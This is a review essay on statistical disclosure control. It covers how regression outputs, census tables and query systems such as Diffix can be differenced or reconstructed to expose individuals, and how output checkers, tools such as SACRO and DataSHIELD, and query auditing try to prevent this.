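*Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients* (Ritchie, 2019) argues that linear regression coefficients carry no substantive risk in realistic environments. It uses "safe" as a relative term, meaning that exceptions are too unlikely to justify a checker's time. The Office for National Statistics saved considerable time by adopting a simple rule for regressions, and its research laboratory cut the target for clearing results from two weeks to two days. The U.S. Census Bureau is more cautious about business data, and its handbook for research data centres covers regression output from economic datasets under the risk of over-concentration.

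Ritchie's argument relies partly on the reader not knowing the explanatory variables. This is reasonable if the output gives only the coefficients, but the argument fails if the output also includes the covariance matrix, because the reader can then calculate all the sums that matter without knowing any record. With one explanatory variable and a positive mean, even the ordinary standard errors are enough if the output also gives the sample size and the residual variance.

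Some users also know the explanatory variables. In *Split leverage*, Rai and Hall (2014) consider an Australian government department that contributed records to a linked dataset and wants to learn a variable that another department supplied. (A researcher who chooses the inputs to a neural network's layer is in much the same position.) The department can fit a regression with and without a chosen person, then solve for that person's value of the variable.

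At the time, the Australian Bureau of Statistics defended its server by refusing regressions with an $R^2$ above 0.95, more than 30 explanatory variables or fewer than 50 records. It also removed high-leverage records, dropped a few others at random and added a little noise to the equations used to estimate the coefficients.

Rai and Hall found a way around the removal of high-leverage records. The department divides the data into two groups in which the target no longer stands out, and requests a regression on each. On its own computer, it then uses the coefficients to predict the outcome for every record and fits one regression to all the predictions. This gives the same result as a regression on the full data, which the server would not have run, because the predictions have the same $X^\top y$ as the real outcomes. The target has high leverage in this regression, so its predicted outcome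 is likely to be close to the true one. Rai and Hall suggest that dropping random records might disrupt the attack, but did not test whether noise would.

Ritchie also argues that researchers usually change several records at once. The 2011 paper states that nobody can identify individual values if the regressions differ by three or more records. A difference of two records does not protect either one once the covariance matrices are released. Suppose the researcher had added (4, 10) and (5, 6) to the original three points. The differences would show that the two new $x$ values sum to 9 and their squares sum to 41, so they are 4 and 5. The outcomes sum to 16 and the products $xy$ sum to 70, so the outcome is 10 for $x = 4$ and 6 for $x = 5$.

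For three records, the sums alone allow infinitely many solutions, but there may be only one if the values must be whole numbers. If three people's ages in whole years sum to 120 and the squares of their ages sum to 4,850, the ages must be 35, 40 and 45. Ritchie's result implies that a department that knows all the explanatory variables can in principle solve for as many outcomes as there are coefficients.

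Dropping a few hundred records from a large sample hides the individuals among them fairly well. The danger arises when a researcher removes one very large company to see whether it drives the result. Ritchie's 2011 paper identifies this as the situation in which differences between regressions are most likely to be noticeable and to be published.

The argument also assumes honest researchers. Ritchie reports no evidence from any country of a researcher rigging a regression to extract a value, and notes that a user of a research data centre can see the records anyway. Remote servers log the code, so the log would show an indicator for one company. These points answer the indicator and leverage attacks well for a facility that vets its users, but less well for a server that releases results automatically. They don't address differencing, because an honest researcher can make it possible just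 by publishing a regression with and without an outlier.

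## Reconstructing a whole dataset from many statistics

The attacks so far expose one record, or a handful, and leave the rest of the dataset secret. With enough releases, an attacker can solve for all the records at once. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol each answer a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that the custodian releases the number of yeses in each pair:

$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + c = 1, \qquad b + c = 2.$$

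Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves $2a = 0$, so Ann said no. The same method gives $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, and would also work for incomes. None of the three groups lies inside another, so a checker who looks for two groups that differ by one person would find nothing wrong.

### Dinur and Nissim's theorem

Custodians can add small errors to their answers to protect the data. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large those errors have to be. The secret is a list $d$ of $n$ bits, one per person. A query names a subset $q$ of the people, and its true answer is the number of ones in that subset, $\sum_{i \in q} d_i$. The custodian may change each answer by at most $E$.

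An attacker who gets answers to all $2^n$ possible queries can always produce a list that differs from $d$ in at most $4E$ places. To protect the data, $E$ must therefore grow in proportion to $n$, which makes the answers useless. If $E$ is $o(\sqrt{n})$, meaning that $E/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, an attacker with realistic resources can reconstruct nearly all of $d$ using about $n(\log n)^2$ randomly chosen queries and a polynomial amount of computing. For any fixed fraction $\varepsilon$, however small, this attacker's list is wrong in fewer than $\varepsilon n$ places, with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

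The $4E$ bound can be proved by considering an attacker who goes through every possible list and keeps any list $c$ whose answers all lie within $E$ of the released ones. The true list $d$ passes this test, so the search always succeeds. For every subset, the counts from $c$ and $d$ both lie within $E$ of the released answer, so they lie within $2E$ of each other. On the subset of people for whom $c$ has a 1 and $d$ has a 0, the two counts differ by exactly the number of people in it, so it has at most $2E$ members. The same argument shows that at most $2E$ people have the opposite mistake, so $c$ is wrong about at most $4E$ people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker would be wrong about at most 40 of them, but the attack is infeasible because it requires asking $2^{1000}$ questions.

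The realistic attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Each noisy answer $\tilde{a}_q$ becomes a pair of inequalities about the unknown values:

$$\tilde{a}_q - E \;\le\; \sum_{i \in q} c_i \;\le\; \tilde{a}_q + E, \qquad 0 \le c_i \le 1.$$

A search restricted to whole numbers can take exponentially long, so the attacker allows fractions and rounds each $c_i$ to 0 or 1 at the end. Suppose the custodian had answered 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8 about the three pairs, with errors of up to 0.2. Then $a + b$ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, $a + c$ between 0.7 and 1.1, and $b + c$ between 1.6 and 2.0. Every solution has $a$ at most 0.45, $b$ at least 0.75 and $c$ at least 0.6, so rounding gives the right answer whichever solution the program finds.

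The square root arises because mistakes only partly cancel. Take 10,000 people and a candidate list that is wrong about 1,000 of them, with 500 mistakes in each direction. A random query includes about half of the mistakes, and the candidate's count typically misses the true count by about 16. If the custodian's answers are accurate to within 5, a candidate that misses by more than 10 is ruled out, which happens on slightly more than half of queries. There are at most $2^{10{,}000}$ candidates, and each query eliminates at least half of the remaining ones with this many mistakes, so about 10,000 queries should eliminate them all. The typical miss grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so errors much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ in the custodian's answers cannot conceal the miss.

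Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, think the required noise is often tolerable. For a million records it is about 1,000, which is small beside a count of several hundred thousand. National totals can tolerate that error, but it would ruin a table for a town of 2,000 people. They also point out that the theorem assumes the custodian adds noise to the answers. If the custodian alters the records first and computes every answer from the altered version, an attacker can reconstruct only the altered version.

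### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. It had first swapped some households' records between areas. It treated the swapped file as confidential but regarded tables made from it as safe. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by current or former Bureau staff, tested that assumption. The final version appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in September 2025 with the same main results.

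They used 34 of the published tables. For each block, the tables give the number of residents by race, by Hispanic origin, by sex and age, and by sex and age within each racial group. For census tracts, which are made up of blocks, the tables also give ages in single years. The inhabited areas account for 5.0 billion independent statistics about 308,745,538 people, or about 16 per person.

Some blocks can be reconstructed by hand. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the race table shows a single White resident. A second table shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. A block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, which includes three women aged 55 to 59, takes a little more work. The table for White residents has one woman of that age, the table for Black residents has two, and nobody on the block is Hispanic. Working through the other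 ages in the same way leaves only one possible set of 16 records.

For the rest of the country, the team wrote every published count as a sum over the unknown records. They then used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to search for whole-number solutions, stopping at the first one found in each area. Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands on every block, so the reconstructed sex and age band are always correct. Only race, Hispanic origin and the exact age of people over 21 remain uncertain.

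An attacker also needs to know whether a solution is the right one. Abowd and colleagues therefore also calculated how much two solutions can differ if both reproduce the published tables. For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, they cannot differ at all when ages are grouped into the 38 bands. These blocks are mostly small, with about 22 residents on average, compared with about 114 in the others. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records can differ from the swapped file. The calculation uses only public data, so an outsider could do it.

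Using more tables allowed more records to be reconstructed with certainty. An earlier run with 32 tables had done this for 82.9 million people. The last two tables, which gave more detail on race, added another 14.3 million.

Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% match the original, unswapped census responses on block, sex, age band, race and Hispanic origin. Only 46.6% match if the exact age is required. The swapped file matches the original responses for 96.4% of people, so the swapping protected few of them.

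### How much would guessing achieve?

An early version of the Census Bureau's attack had a match rate of 46.48% on exact age. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how much of this was luck. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people, then drew random combinations of age and sex, and found that somebody on the block matched in 52.6% of cases. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and Hispanic origin would be right 77.8% of the time, so the expected match rate on all the characteristics was 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. They also noticed that the Bureau had found more matches on large blocks than on small ones, although reconstruction should work best on small ones.

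The Bureau replied in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) that each real person may count as a match only once. Suppose that a block of 100 people includes one 50-year-old woman. An attacker who guesses that all 100 are 50-year-old women has got one record right, but the simulation would count 100 matches. Guessing that everyone in the country was a 50-year-old woman would score about 57%, although fewer than 1% of Americans were. This is a serious flaw in the simulation. The flaw matters least on blocks with fewer than ten people. On those blocks, Ruggles and Van Riper's own random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on all the characteristics.

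Another reason they suspected luck was that the Bureau's match rate hardly fell, from 44.6% to 42.7%, when it swapped half of all households in a test. In a later test with one-to-one matching and age bands, Abowd and colleagues found that swapping had a much larger effect. Agreement with the original responses was 91.1% after swapping 5% of households and 62.6% after swapping half.

But the demand for a comparison with guessing was reasonable, and it turned out to matter for re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record. The team simulated an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, finds the reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and reads off that person's race and Hispanic origin. One list came from commercial data of the time. The other came from the census responses themselves, to represent an attacker with very good information.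 The table gives the share of these inferences that were correct:

| Source of race and Hispanic origin | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Isolated minority residents, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's residents | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

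The critics were right about the population as a whole. An attacker with the commercial list would have done better to ignore the reconstruction and assume that everyone resembles their neighbours. Francis (2022) had shown much the same with real census data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, and called guessing from neighbours a "non-attack" because it uses only the kind of inference that census tables are supposed to allow.

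The last column is much harder to dismiss. It covers people who differ from the majority on their block, who are the only ones there with their sex and age band, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. A guesser is nearly always wrong about them, and the tables can expose them only because they filled in the census. Of about 3.4 million such people, the attacker made an inference about 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million.

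### Is a reconstructed record a breach?

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer warn against measuring re-identification risk by the quality of a reconstruction, because this exaggerates the risk. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) likewise separates the share of records that an attacker reconstructs correctly from the share of those that the attacker can match to a real person. The census figures support the distinction. Although 91.9% of reconstructed records were right, the attacker with the commercial list correctly identified only 23.9% of the people on it, compared with 75.5% for the attacker with the accurate list. Both attackers used the same tables, so the gap depends on what else the attacker knows, which the Bureau cannot control.

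A further objection is that many different sets of records may fit the same tables. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) describes the number of possible reconstructions as practically infinite, each assigning different identities. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) repeats the general point. Jarmin and colleagues answer that Muralidhar's test left out important tables and used the wrong categories. The number of solutions is also a poor measure of safety. If the tables don't determine the exact ages of 50 adults, there may be billions of solutions that all agree on everyone's race.

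Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer are more convincing on geography. They argue that the exact population counts for every block in the 2010 tables matter more than the method of protection. The one resident of the Yankton block, for example, would have been much harder to find in a table for the whole town. For 2020, the Bureau used a framework called differential privacy to add noise at every level below the state.

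Whether anyone would attempt such an attack is a separate question. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using data from these censuses to reveal an identified person's answers. Breaches could go undocumented, however, because according to Jarmin and colleagues the Bureau generally refuses to confirm suspected ones, and a successful attacker has little reason to report one. Ruggles and Van Riper add that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often easy to find elsewhere. But *Research highlights*, a post on the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, describes two studies of more harmful uses. In one, an attacker reconstructs records from successive releases and looks for people whose recorded sex has changed, which could reveal that they are transgender. In the other, an attacker uses public statistics to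 identify families who break the occupancy rules of subsidised housing.

### Attacks on a live query system

Unlike the Census Bureau, which chose the tables it published, a query system lets users choose their own questions. Diffix is one such commercial system. Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye (2024), in *QueryCheetah*, call it the most heavily studied query system without a formal privacy guarantee. Diffix withholds very small counts, adds noise and rounds the result. Repeating a question returns the same noise, so averaging the answers does not remove it.

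Diffix also adds more noise to queries with more conditions. For each condition, it adds two random amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, part of this noise is there to prevent simple versions of Dinur and Nissim's attack, which needs random subsets of people. To select half of 1,000 people by excluding the others one at a time, a user would need 500 conditions. The noise would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 500}$, or about 32, which is the square root of the number of people and about as much noise as the theorem requires.

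Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, a co-author of the original theorem, found a way round this by selecting people with an arithmetic formula applied to their identification numbers. One such condition picks out a subset that behaves much like a random one. With two conditions instead of 500, the standard deviation falls from 32 to 2. They then fed the answers into a linear program and reconstructed secret values in a real dataset. The attack was part of a programme in which Diffix's developers paid experts to break the system.

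Diffix's developers added defences after each successful attack, and researchers then found weaknesses in those defences. Stevanoski and colleagues count four attacks found by hand or with some automation: two reconstructions, one that infers a person's secret attribute, and one that detects whether a person is in the data. The latest version of Diffix altogether forbids conditions, which are needed for all the known attacks but also for most ordinary analysis.

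More recently, researchers have automated the search for attacks. An attack consists of a set of queries and a rule for combining the answers, and QuerySnout was the first method to find both without human help. It uses an evolutionary search to improve a population of query sets. Its attacks infer one person's secret attribute, and against Diffix they match or outperform the best attacks designed by experts. Even a restricted version of Diffix's query language allows about $10^{131}$ sets of 100 queries.

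QueryCheetah searches for attacks by improving a single set of queries through small changes. It needs 25 times as many steps as QuerySnout, but each step is 450 times faster, so the search is 18 times faster overall. Stevanoski and colleagues report that it finds stronger attacks than earlier methods. It also found attacks in parts of the query language that nobody had exploited, and ways around defences that the developers had added to stop earlier attacks. Custodians can run the same search on their own systems, which helps because nobody can list every attack in advance. However, a search that finds no attacks is only weak evidence that a system is safe, since it covers a tiny part of the space of possible attacks.

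### Research outputs are fewer and less regular

Nobody has reconstructed a whole dataset from the outputs of a secure research environment the way the Census Bureau did from its own tables. The review article *Anonymization* cites the census as the only known successful linear reconstruction from real statistics that the attacker did not choose. Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that heavy noise is not needed to protect privacy if the number of queries grows more slowly than the database. The census attack had 16 independent statistics per person. If 200 projects on the records of 20 million patients each released 10,000 numbers, there would be one number for every ten patients, so reconstructing the whole dataset would be impossible unless the attacker already knew most of it.

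The average can mislead, however, because releases tend to cluster. The census attack succeeded with certainty mainly on blocks of about 22 people, where many tables constrained a small system of equations. A register of 300 people with a rare disease could be similarly vulnerable after 30 papers, even if it belongs to a database of millions. Minimum cell-size thresholds help here. The census tables had none, and many of their cells contained a single person.

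Irregular outputs are also harder to turn into equations. An attacker has to know which records a number covers, and researchers exclude people for missing data, define variables differently and use different versions of the dataset. But an attacker can treat a small discrepancy as noise. If researchers excluded at most five people without identifying them, the published counts are off by at most five, and the attacker can still use linear programming when the group is large enough. Irregular categories can help the attacker, since each new set of age bands adds equations.

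Reconstructing a dataset from regressions is harder. The review describes an extension of Dinur and Nissim's attack to linear and logistic regression, but the attacker must already know all but one attribute of everyone in the dataset. The government department in Rai and Hall's attack might know that much, but few outsiders would.

An attacker may not need to reconstruct the whole dataset. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) focuses on small releases that many different datasets would fit. According to *Research highlights*, the attacker lists possible claims, such as "exactly one person on this block is 70", then uses integer programming to test whether each claim holds in every dataset that fits the statistics. The claims that pass are certain, even though most of the records remain unknown.

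A facility therefore cannot rely on having released too little for anyone to reconstruct the whole dataset. Jarmin and colleagues argue that a measure of disclosure risk should apply to tables, regression coefficients and individual records alike, because an agency has to assess each proposed release together with everything it has already released from the same source.

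## How output checkers keep track of earlier releases

Most output checkers usually judge an output on its own and look back at earlier releases only if something about it seems familiar. Jarmin and colleagues recommend instead that checkers assess each release together with all the earlier ones.

### From request to release

Suppose a researcher wants to release a table of average grant income by year and grant type. In a facility that uses SACRO, the toolkit that Preen and colleagues describe, the researcher types the usual command with "acro" in front of it. This runs ACRO, the package at the core of SACRO, which makes the table and tests every cell. By default, it applies a threshold of ten records and the usual dominance checks. Nobody could check dominance from the finished table, but ACRO can because it runs while the records are still available. In Preen and colleagues' example, seven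 of the 24 cells fail, six of them because they rest on too few records.

The researcher can blank the failing cells, redesign the table, or request an exception with a reason. ACRO then saves the outputs with a report of every test. A human checker opens these in a viewer that highlights the failing cells and records the checker's decisions. The checker approves or rejects each output and packages the approved ones for release. A pass from ACRO means that a table has met the minimum tests that staff would otherwise carry out by hand, but it does not certify that the table is safe.

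The appropriate tests depend on the kind of statistic, and there are too many kinds to write rules for each. Ritchie and colleagues therefore sorted 110 of them into 14 "statbarns" (statistical barns). The statistics in a barn have a similar mathematical form, carry the same risks and need the same remedies. For example, pie charts belong with frequency tables, and means belong with totals. Each barn is either "safe", needing only a quick check, or "unsafe". Two of the safe barns, one for hypothesis tests and one for regressions and correlations, hold 77 of the 110 statistics. According to *Quantitative Data*, an online overview of output checking, all the barns except cluster analysis and linked tables had full descriptions by July 2025.

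Facilities differ in how they treat an output that fails a test. The threshold is a hard limit in a rules-based system but a rule of thumb in a principles-based one, where a researcher can ask for an exception if the output is harmless and important to the research, and such requests are rare. The checker in a principles-based system can also refuse an output that meets the threshold. *Quantitative Data* reports that all the major British facilities for social science and public health are principles-based, except in Northern Ireland, and that fixed rules work well for remote job services.

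A principles-based checker could consider earlier releases, but Ritchie's guide seldom mentions them. Its criteria for approving a frequency table cover small counts, full or empty cells, and categories that imply a missing one. It covers differencing between tables only when a researcher wants an exception. A table that meets the criteria is released, even if subtracting it from last month's table would expose someone.

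*Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, by Alves and Ritchie, treats output checking as an operational process, and Ritchie's guide uses the paper's categories to divide up the work. About 90% of requests are "runners", which need no statistical skill to check and which software could clear. Another 9% need some judgement, and 1% involve a new kind of statistic.

### Why the software does not compare outputs

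Preen and colleagues write that fully automated tools cannot deal with differencing. ACRO does not check for it, for two reasons. The first is that facilities often have no clear rules for comparing outputs, so there is little to automate. The second is that ACRO intercepts a command as it runs, whereas comparing finished outputs would require the researcher to find the earlier ones and describe them in much more detail. The developers are looking into flagging possible differencing among the outputs of one session and building a library of past outputs.

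Two older programs, tauArgus and sdcTable, can automatically find disclosures across several tables, but only after someone writes a description of each table. This is worth the effort for a statistical office that publishes the same tables every year, but not for a researcher whose tables are all different.

DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* presents its toolkit as a way to relieve a bottleneck in output checking while leaving the release decision to a person. According to *Quantitative Data*, all the UK's secure facilities for social science plan to adopt SACRO, as do most of those for public health. If it succeeds, facilities will be able to release more outputs with the same staff, and the number of pairs of outputs that nobody has compared will grow faster than the number of outputs.

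### What the guidance says

Ritchie's guide includes a list of questions that output checkers ask, one of which is whether to check what the facility has released before. The answer is "In general no", unless the checker suspects several releases of nearly identical outputs. A checker who does not look at past releases can form that suspicion only from memory or from seeing similar outputs in the same request.

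The guide does try to limit the number of releases. It tells checkers to refuse outputs that the researcher does not need, partly because each extra output may increase the risk of disclosure when combined with others. It also describes two arrangements with researchers who wanted a lot of tables. In one, the facility raised the threshold from 10 to 20 and then validated the researcher's program instead of every table. Reading the program may protect against differencing better than the higher threshold does, because it shows how the researcher defined the groups. In the other, a researcher who wanted a large table had "two chances" to get it right, after which the facility would release no more versions. This limit gives an outsider only one pair of versions to subtract, whereas five versions would give ten pairs.

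Safe Researcher Training, a course for people who want to use UK facilities, shows students two tables that differ only in that one leaves out diabetics. The slide says that there is "no theoretical solution" and suggests higher limits as an ad hoc solution.

The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers English education records held by the Office for National Statistics, prohibits successive regressions that differ by fewer than 10 observations. Ritchie's guide has no such rule because it treats regression coefficients as impossible to difference. The department's rule would stop a researcher from publishing the same regression with and without one outlier. However, a checker who compares only the two sample sizes would miss a case where the researcher removed one person and added another. A difference of ten records may also be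 too small if the reader already knows the explanatory variables.

The department also requires researchers to recalculate totals after suppressing a cell. Anyone who wants to release a count below the threshold must explain why it would not identify people even when combined with statistics that are already public, but counts above the threshold need no such explanation.

OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* warns researchers about comparisons between tables. In its example, subtracting a table for men from a table for everybody shows that the only woman aged 21 to 30 has heart disease. The Honest Broker Service in Northern Ireland goes furthest by requiring researchers to compare new tables with those it has already cleared.

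### Why checkers seldom look back

Ritchie's advice makes sense if researchers act in good faith and projects analyse the data so differently that their outputs are rarely comparable. Another assumption is that researchers have no reason to smuggle a disclosure out in a pair of tables, because they can already see the records.

Under the first assumption, the researcher has no motive to misuse the outputs, but people who read them may. An honest researcher can still publish two outputs that reveal confidential information when a reader compares them.

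It does not hold at all for remote jobs, where users submit code without seeing the records. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, acknowledge that such a user could learn about individuals from differences between tables. They argue that the server stores every request, that an attack would not look like genuine research, and that the manager would probably notice it quickly. A manager might plausibly notice a crude attack that needs hundreds of odd queries, but one pair of regressions, run with and without a large company, looks like any other robustness check.

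The evidence that researchers act in good faith is mixed. Ritchie and Smith report no confidentiality breaches in over 10,000 requests to LISSY, a job server for international income data. But Australia's Remote Access Data Library, a similar system, suffered several deliberate attacks in which users worked together to get around its limits. The attackers wanted more control over the data and were not trying to identify anyone, so they may have considered themselves honest researchers.

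The assumption that projects are hard to compare is better supported. UWE Bristol's *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks* contrasts research with official statistics, where an office produces similar tables every year and tries to keep them consistent. Researchers each prepare the data in their own way, often without fully explaining what they did. Ritchie and Smith have tried and failed to reproduce published results using the researchers' own data and code. An outsider who cannot tell which records a table covers will have trouble finding another table that differs by exactly one person. Some experts even argue that more outputs create a "sea of confusion" that makes the data safer.

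This protection depends on poor documentation, so it weakens whenever projects share a standard data extract or publish working code. It is also weaker against reconstruction, which can tolerate small mismatches. It does not apply within a project, where one team uses the same definitions for years, and Ritchie's guide accepts that differencing is likely to be a problem there.

### Two facilities with the same data

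Different facilities often hold copies of the same dataset. The Office for National Statistics and the UK Data Archive, for example, have many datasets in common. Ritchie and Smith consider whether someone could combine the outputs of two such facilities, but they reason through possible cases rather than compare real outputs.

They first imagine an attacker who produces a table in one facility and the same table with one extra person in the other. They dismiss this attack because the attacker can already see the data, but their discussion explicitly includes remote job servers, whose users can't see it. Someone with accounts on two job servers could request one table from each, and neither server's log would show anything unusual.

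Next they consider an outsider who compares published outputs from two facilities with different thresholds. They argue that the outputs from the facility with the higher threshold add nothing useful to those from the other. This is true of small counts that one facility publishes and the other withholds, but not of differencing. If one facility publishes a count of 24 and the other publishes 23 for the same group without one person, the outsider needs both counts to learn about that person.

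Ritchie and Smith take a third case more seriously. An employer contributes 1,000 employment records, an analyst links them to health data, and a published table shows that all 1,000 people have a heart problem. The employer then knows this about every one of them. If the analyst had dropped ten records first, the employer would still be fairly sure about any given employee. Ritchie and Smith call this a potential problem that is hard to quantify, but consider the risk manageable for now. The usual check for full cells would catch this table, but not the attack that Rai and Hall describe, in which a government department uses regressions to learn about people whose records it supplied.

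### Keeping track within a study

The Scottish health service compares new outputs with earlier ones from the same study, and Diack's 2019 project at the University of Stirling shows how much work this takes. The service's eDRIS team had reviewed over 400 items a month since 2015, at an average of about half a day each, which is roughly 200 working days a month, or full-time work for about ten people. An average study made 130 requests for release. Comparing each request with every other would take 8,385 comparisons, and a request may contain several tables. A senior member of the team called these comparisons especially time-consuming and prone to error.

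Nancy Burns of National Records of Scotland had found a shortcut, which was to keep a spreadsheet of the categories that each table uses. In Diack's illustration, five tables divide people by year of birth:

| Tables | Year-of-birth groups |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1971–80, 1981–90 |
| 2 and 3 | 1971–74, 1975–78, 1979–82, 1983–86, 1987–90 |
| 5 | 1971–75, 1976–80, 1981–85, 1986–90 |

When table 5 arrives, the checker can see that its groups fit exactly inside those of tables 1 and 4, so comparing them isolates nobody. But subtracting the 1971–74 group in table 2 or 3 from the 1971–75 group in table 5 leaves the people born in 1975, so the checker only needs to compare table 5 with tables 2 and 3.

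Diack turned this into a package for the programming language R. The researcher fills in a short form describing the variables and categories in each table, and the package lists the tables that use the same variable with different categories. It also draws a network in which lines connect the tables that share a variable. Diack tried it on 28 tables from a doctoral project on children's dental health. If the last four had been a new request, the package would have cleared two and listed the earlier tables to compare with the other two.

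The package raised some false alarms because it treated every table of simple counts as using one variable called "frequency". More seriously, it compares the tables' categories but not the groups of people they cover. OpenSAFELY's two tables, one for everybody and one for men, have identical age bands, so the package would not list age as a risk. The form collects the number of people in each table, but the package did not yet use that number.

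### Automatic limits and logs

The problem is harder for DataSHIELD, a set of R packages for analysing confidential data held at several sites, because no human checks its outputs. Its users never see the records. *Statement* (Avraam, Burton and colleagues, 2022) describes eight built-in limits, such as a minimum cell count and a maximum number of terms in a regression. Only the data custodian can change these limits. The server also logs every command.

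The developers distinguish between disclosures that take one command and those that take several. They found, for example, that a function meant for categories would print every value of a continuous variable. In a log, such a command looks the same as legitimate use, so the developers have to fix or remove the function. An attack in several steps needs particular commands in a particular order, and software could search the logs for that pattern.

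Huth and colleagues, in Munich and Bonn, had just shown that such attacks work by finding a sequence of permitted commands that recovers individual records from DataSHIELD. They told the developers three weeks before publishing it. Avraam and colleagues replied that this did not materially change the protection of data in projects with strong access agreements, which usually forbid attempts to identify people. They believed they could detect every multi-step attack reported so far by extending and analysing the logs, but said this would take significant further work. Until then, the logs were mainly useful for investigating suspected disclosures after the results had left the system.

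Both approaches look for known warning signs. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Output Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Elliot, Little and Allmendinger, 2025) instead proposes measuring what a set of outputs discloses. The program starts with 32 random datasets and repeatedly combines and alters them, favouring those that come closest to reproducing the released results. After 2,000 rounds, the checker tests how well the resulting artificial records predict facts about real people.

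Elliot and colleagues tried this on a regression that predicts whether people own or rent their home, using 50,357 British census records. To separate disclosure from ordinary statistical inference, they ran the regression on half of the records. The artificial data gave the right answer 50.6% of the time for people in that half and 49.8% for people in the other half, so the regression revealed almost nothing specific to the people whose records it used. In principle the program could process every output from a dataset at once, but they tested only one regression and do not yet know whether the method is fast enough for routine use. The accuracy figures are also averages over thousands of people, so they would barely change if a pair of outputs exposed one person.

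### How often differencing happens

Elliot and colleagues write that there have been no known attacks on statistical outputs. They presumably mean attacks by real intruders, since researchers have reconstructed census records and broken commercial query systems. Ritchie's guide states that there is "very little evidence to support or refute" the risk of differencing in research environments. There is some evidence of a problem in official statistics, where tables are consistent by design. Ritchie and Smith warn that statistical offices rely too heavily on software that cannot handle their largest sets of tables, and that fixing these sets by hand can leave tables that a reader could easily link to expose confidential figures.

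The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Facilities that do not compare their outputs will not discover that they have exposed someone, and no log records when a reader subtracts one published table from another.

In 2018 Ritchie and Smith were running a project to look for real differencing risks among the outputs of many researchers who used the same dataset. They doubted that any result would end the dispute over these risks, because one side would still say "you can't prove that you're right" and the other "you can't find evidence to show that I'm wrong". A facility could at least count how many people its own archive of released outputs exposes, and that count would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

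## Refusals, noise and privacy budgets as running limits

Searching an archive for disclosures finds exposed people only after the results are public. A facility could instead base each new decision on everything it has already released. It could refuse any result that would complete a disclosure, add noise that remains when someone combines results, or count every release against a privacy budget, which caps the total privacy loss.

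### Refusing the last piece

Gomatam and colleagues describe a server that assigns a disclosure risk $R(Q_1, \ldots, Q_m)$ to the whole set of queries it has answered. When a new query arrives, the server calculates the risk with that query included and refuses to answer if the risk is above a limit.

For regressions, they measure how well someone could predict a sensitive variable from the released results, including what those results imply about relationships the server has withheld. If house value has a correlation of 0.9 with both income and medical spending, then the correlation between income and medical spending must lie between 0.62 and 1. If both released correlations were 0.3, the third could be anything from −0.82 to 1. The risk is the share of variation explained, averaged over all the regressions that remain possible.

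A server can work this out in advance for a fixed set of answers. A dynamic server, which takes queries as they come, is harder to run because each answer makes others unanswerable. Suppose that three people have incomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the server answers any sum that does not determine somebody's income. It gives one researcher $a + b$ and another $a + c$. It must then refuse a third researcher who asks for $b + c$, because the three sums together would determine every value, as in the example of Ann, Bob and Carol. It must also refuse $a + b + c$, since subtracting $a + b$ would leave $c$. The server has reached what Gomatam and colleagues call a terminal state, in which it can answer nothing new.

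If the first researcher had asked for $a + b + c$, the server would have reached this state after one answer instead of two. An early user can therefore determine what everyone else may learn, deliberately or by accident. Gomatam and colleagues call this a problem of user equity, and they leave open whether dynamic servers are possible.

Keeping a separate account for each user would be fairer, but users could then pool their answers. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists such collusion as one of the two main problems with refusing queries, along with the computing power needed to keep track of past queries.

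A simple cap on the number of queries avoids that computation, but the cap has to be low. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on auditing synthetic datasets, simulates an attacker who knows which 400 records a server uses and requests statistics that give each record a random plus or minus sign. The attacker recovered on average 64% of the secret labels with 40 queries and 84% with 200. The attacker recovered every label in half of the runs with 360 queries and in all of them with 400.

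### What a refusal reveals

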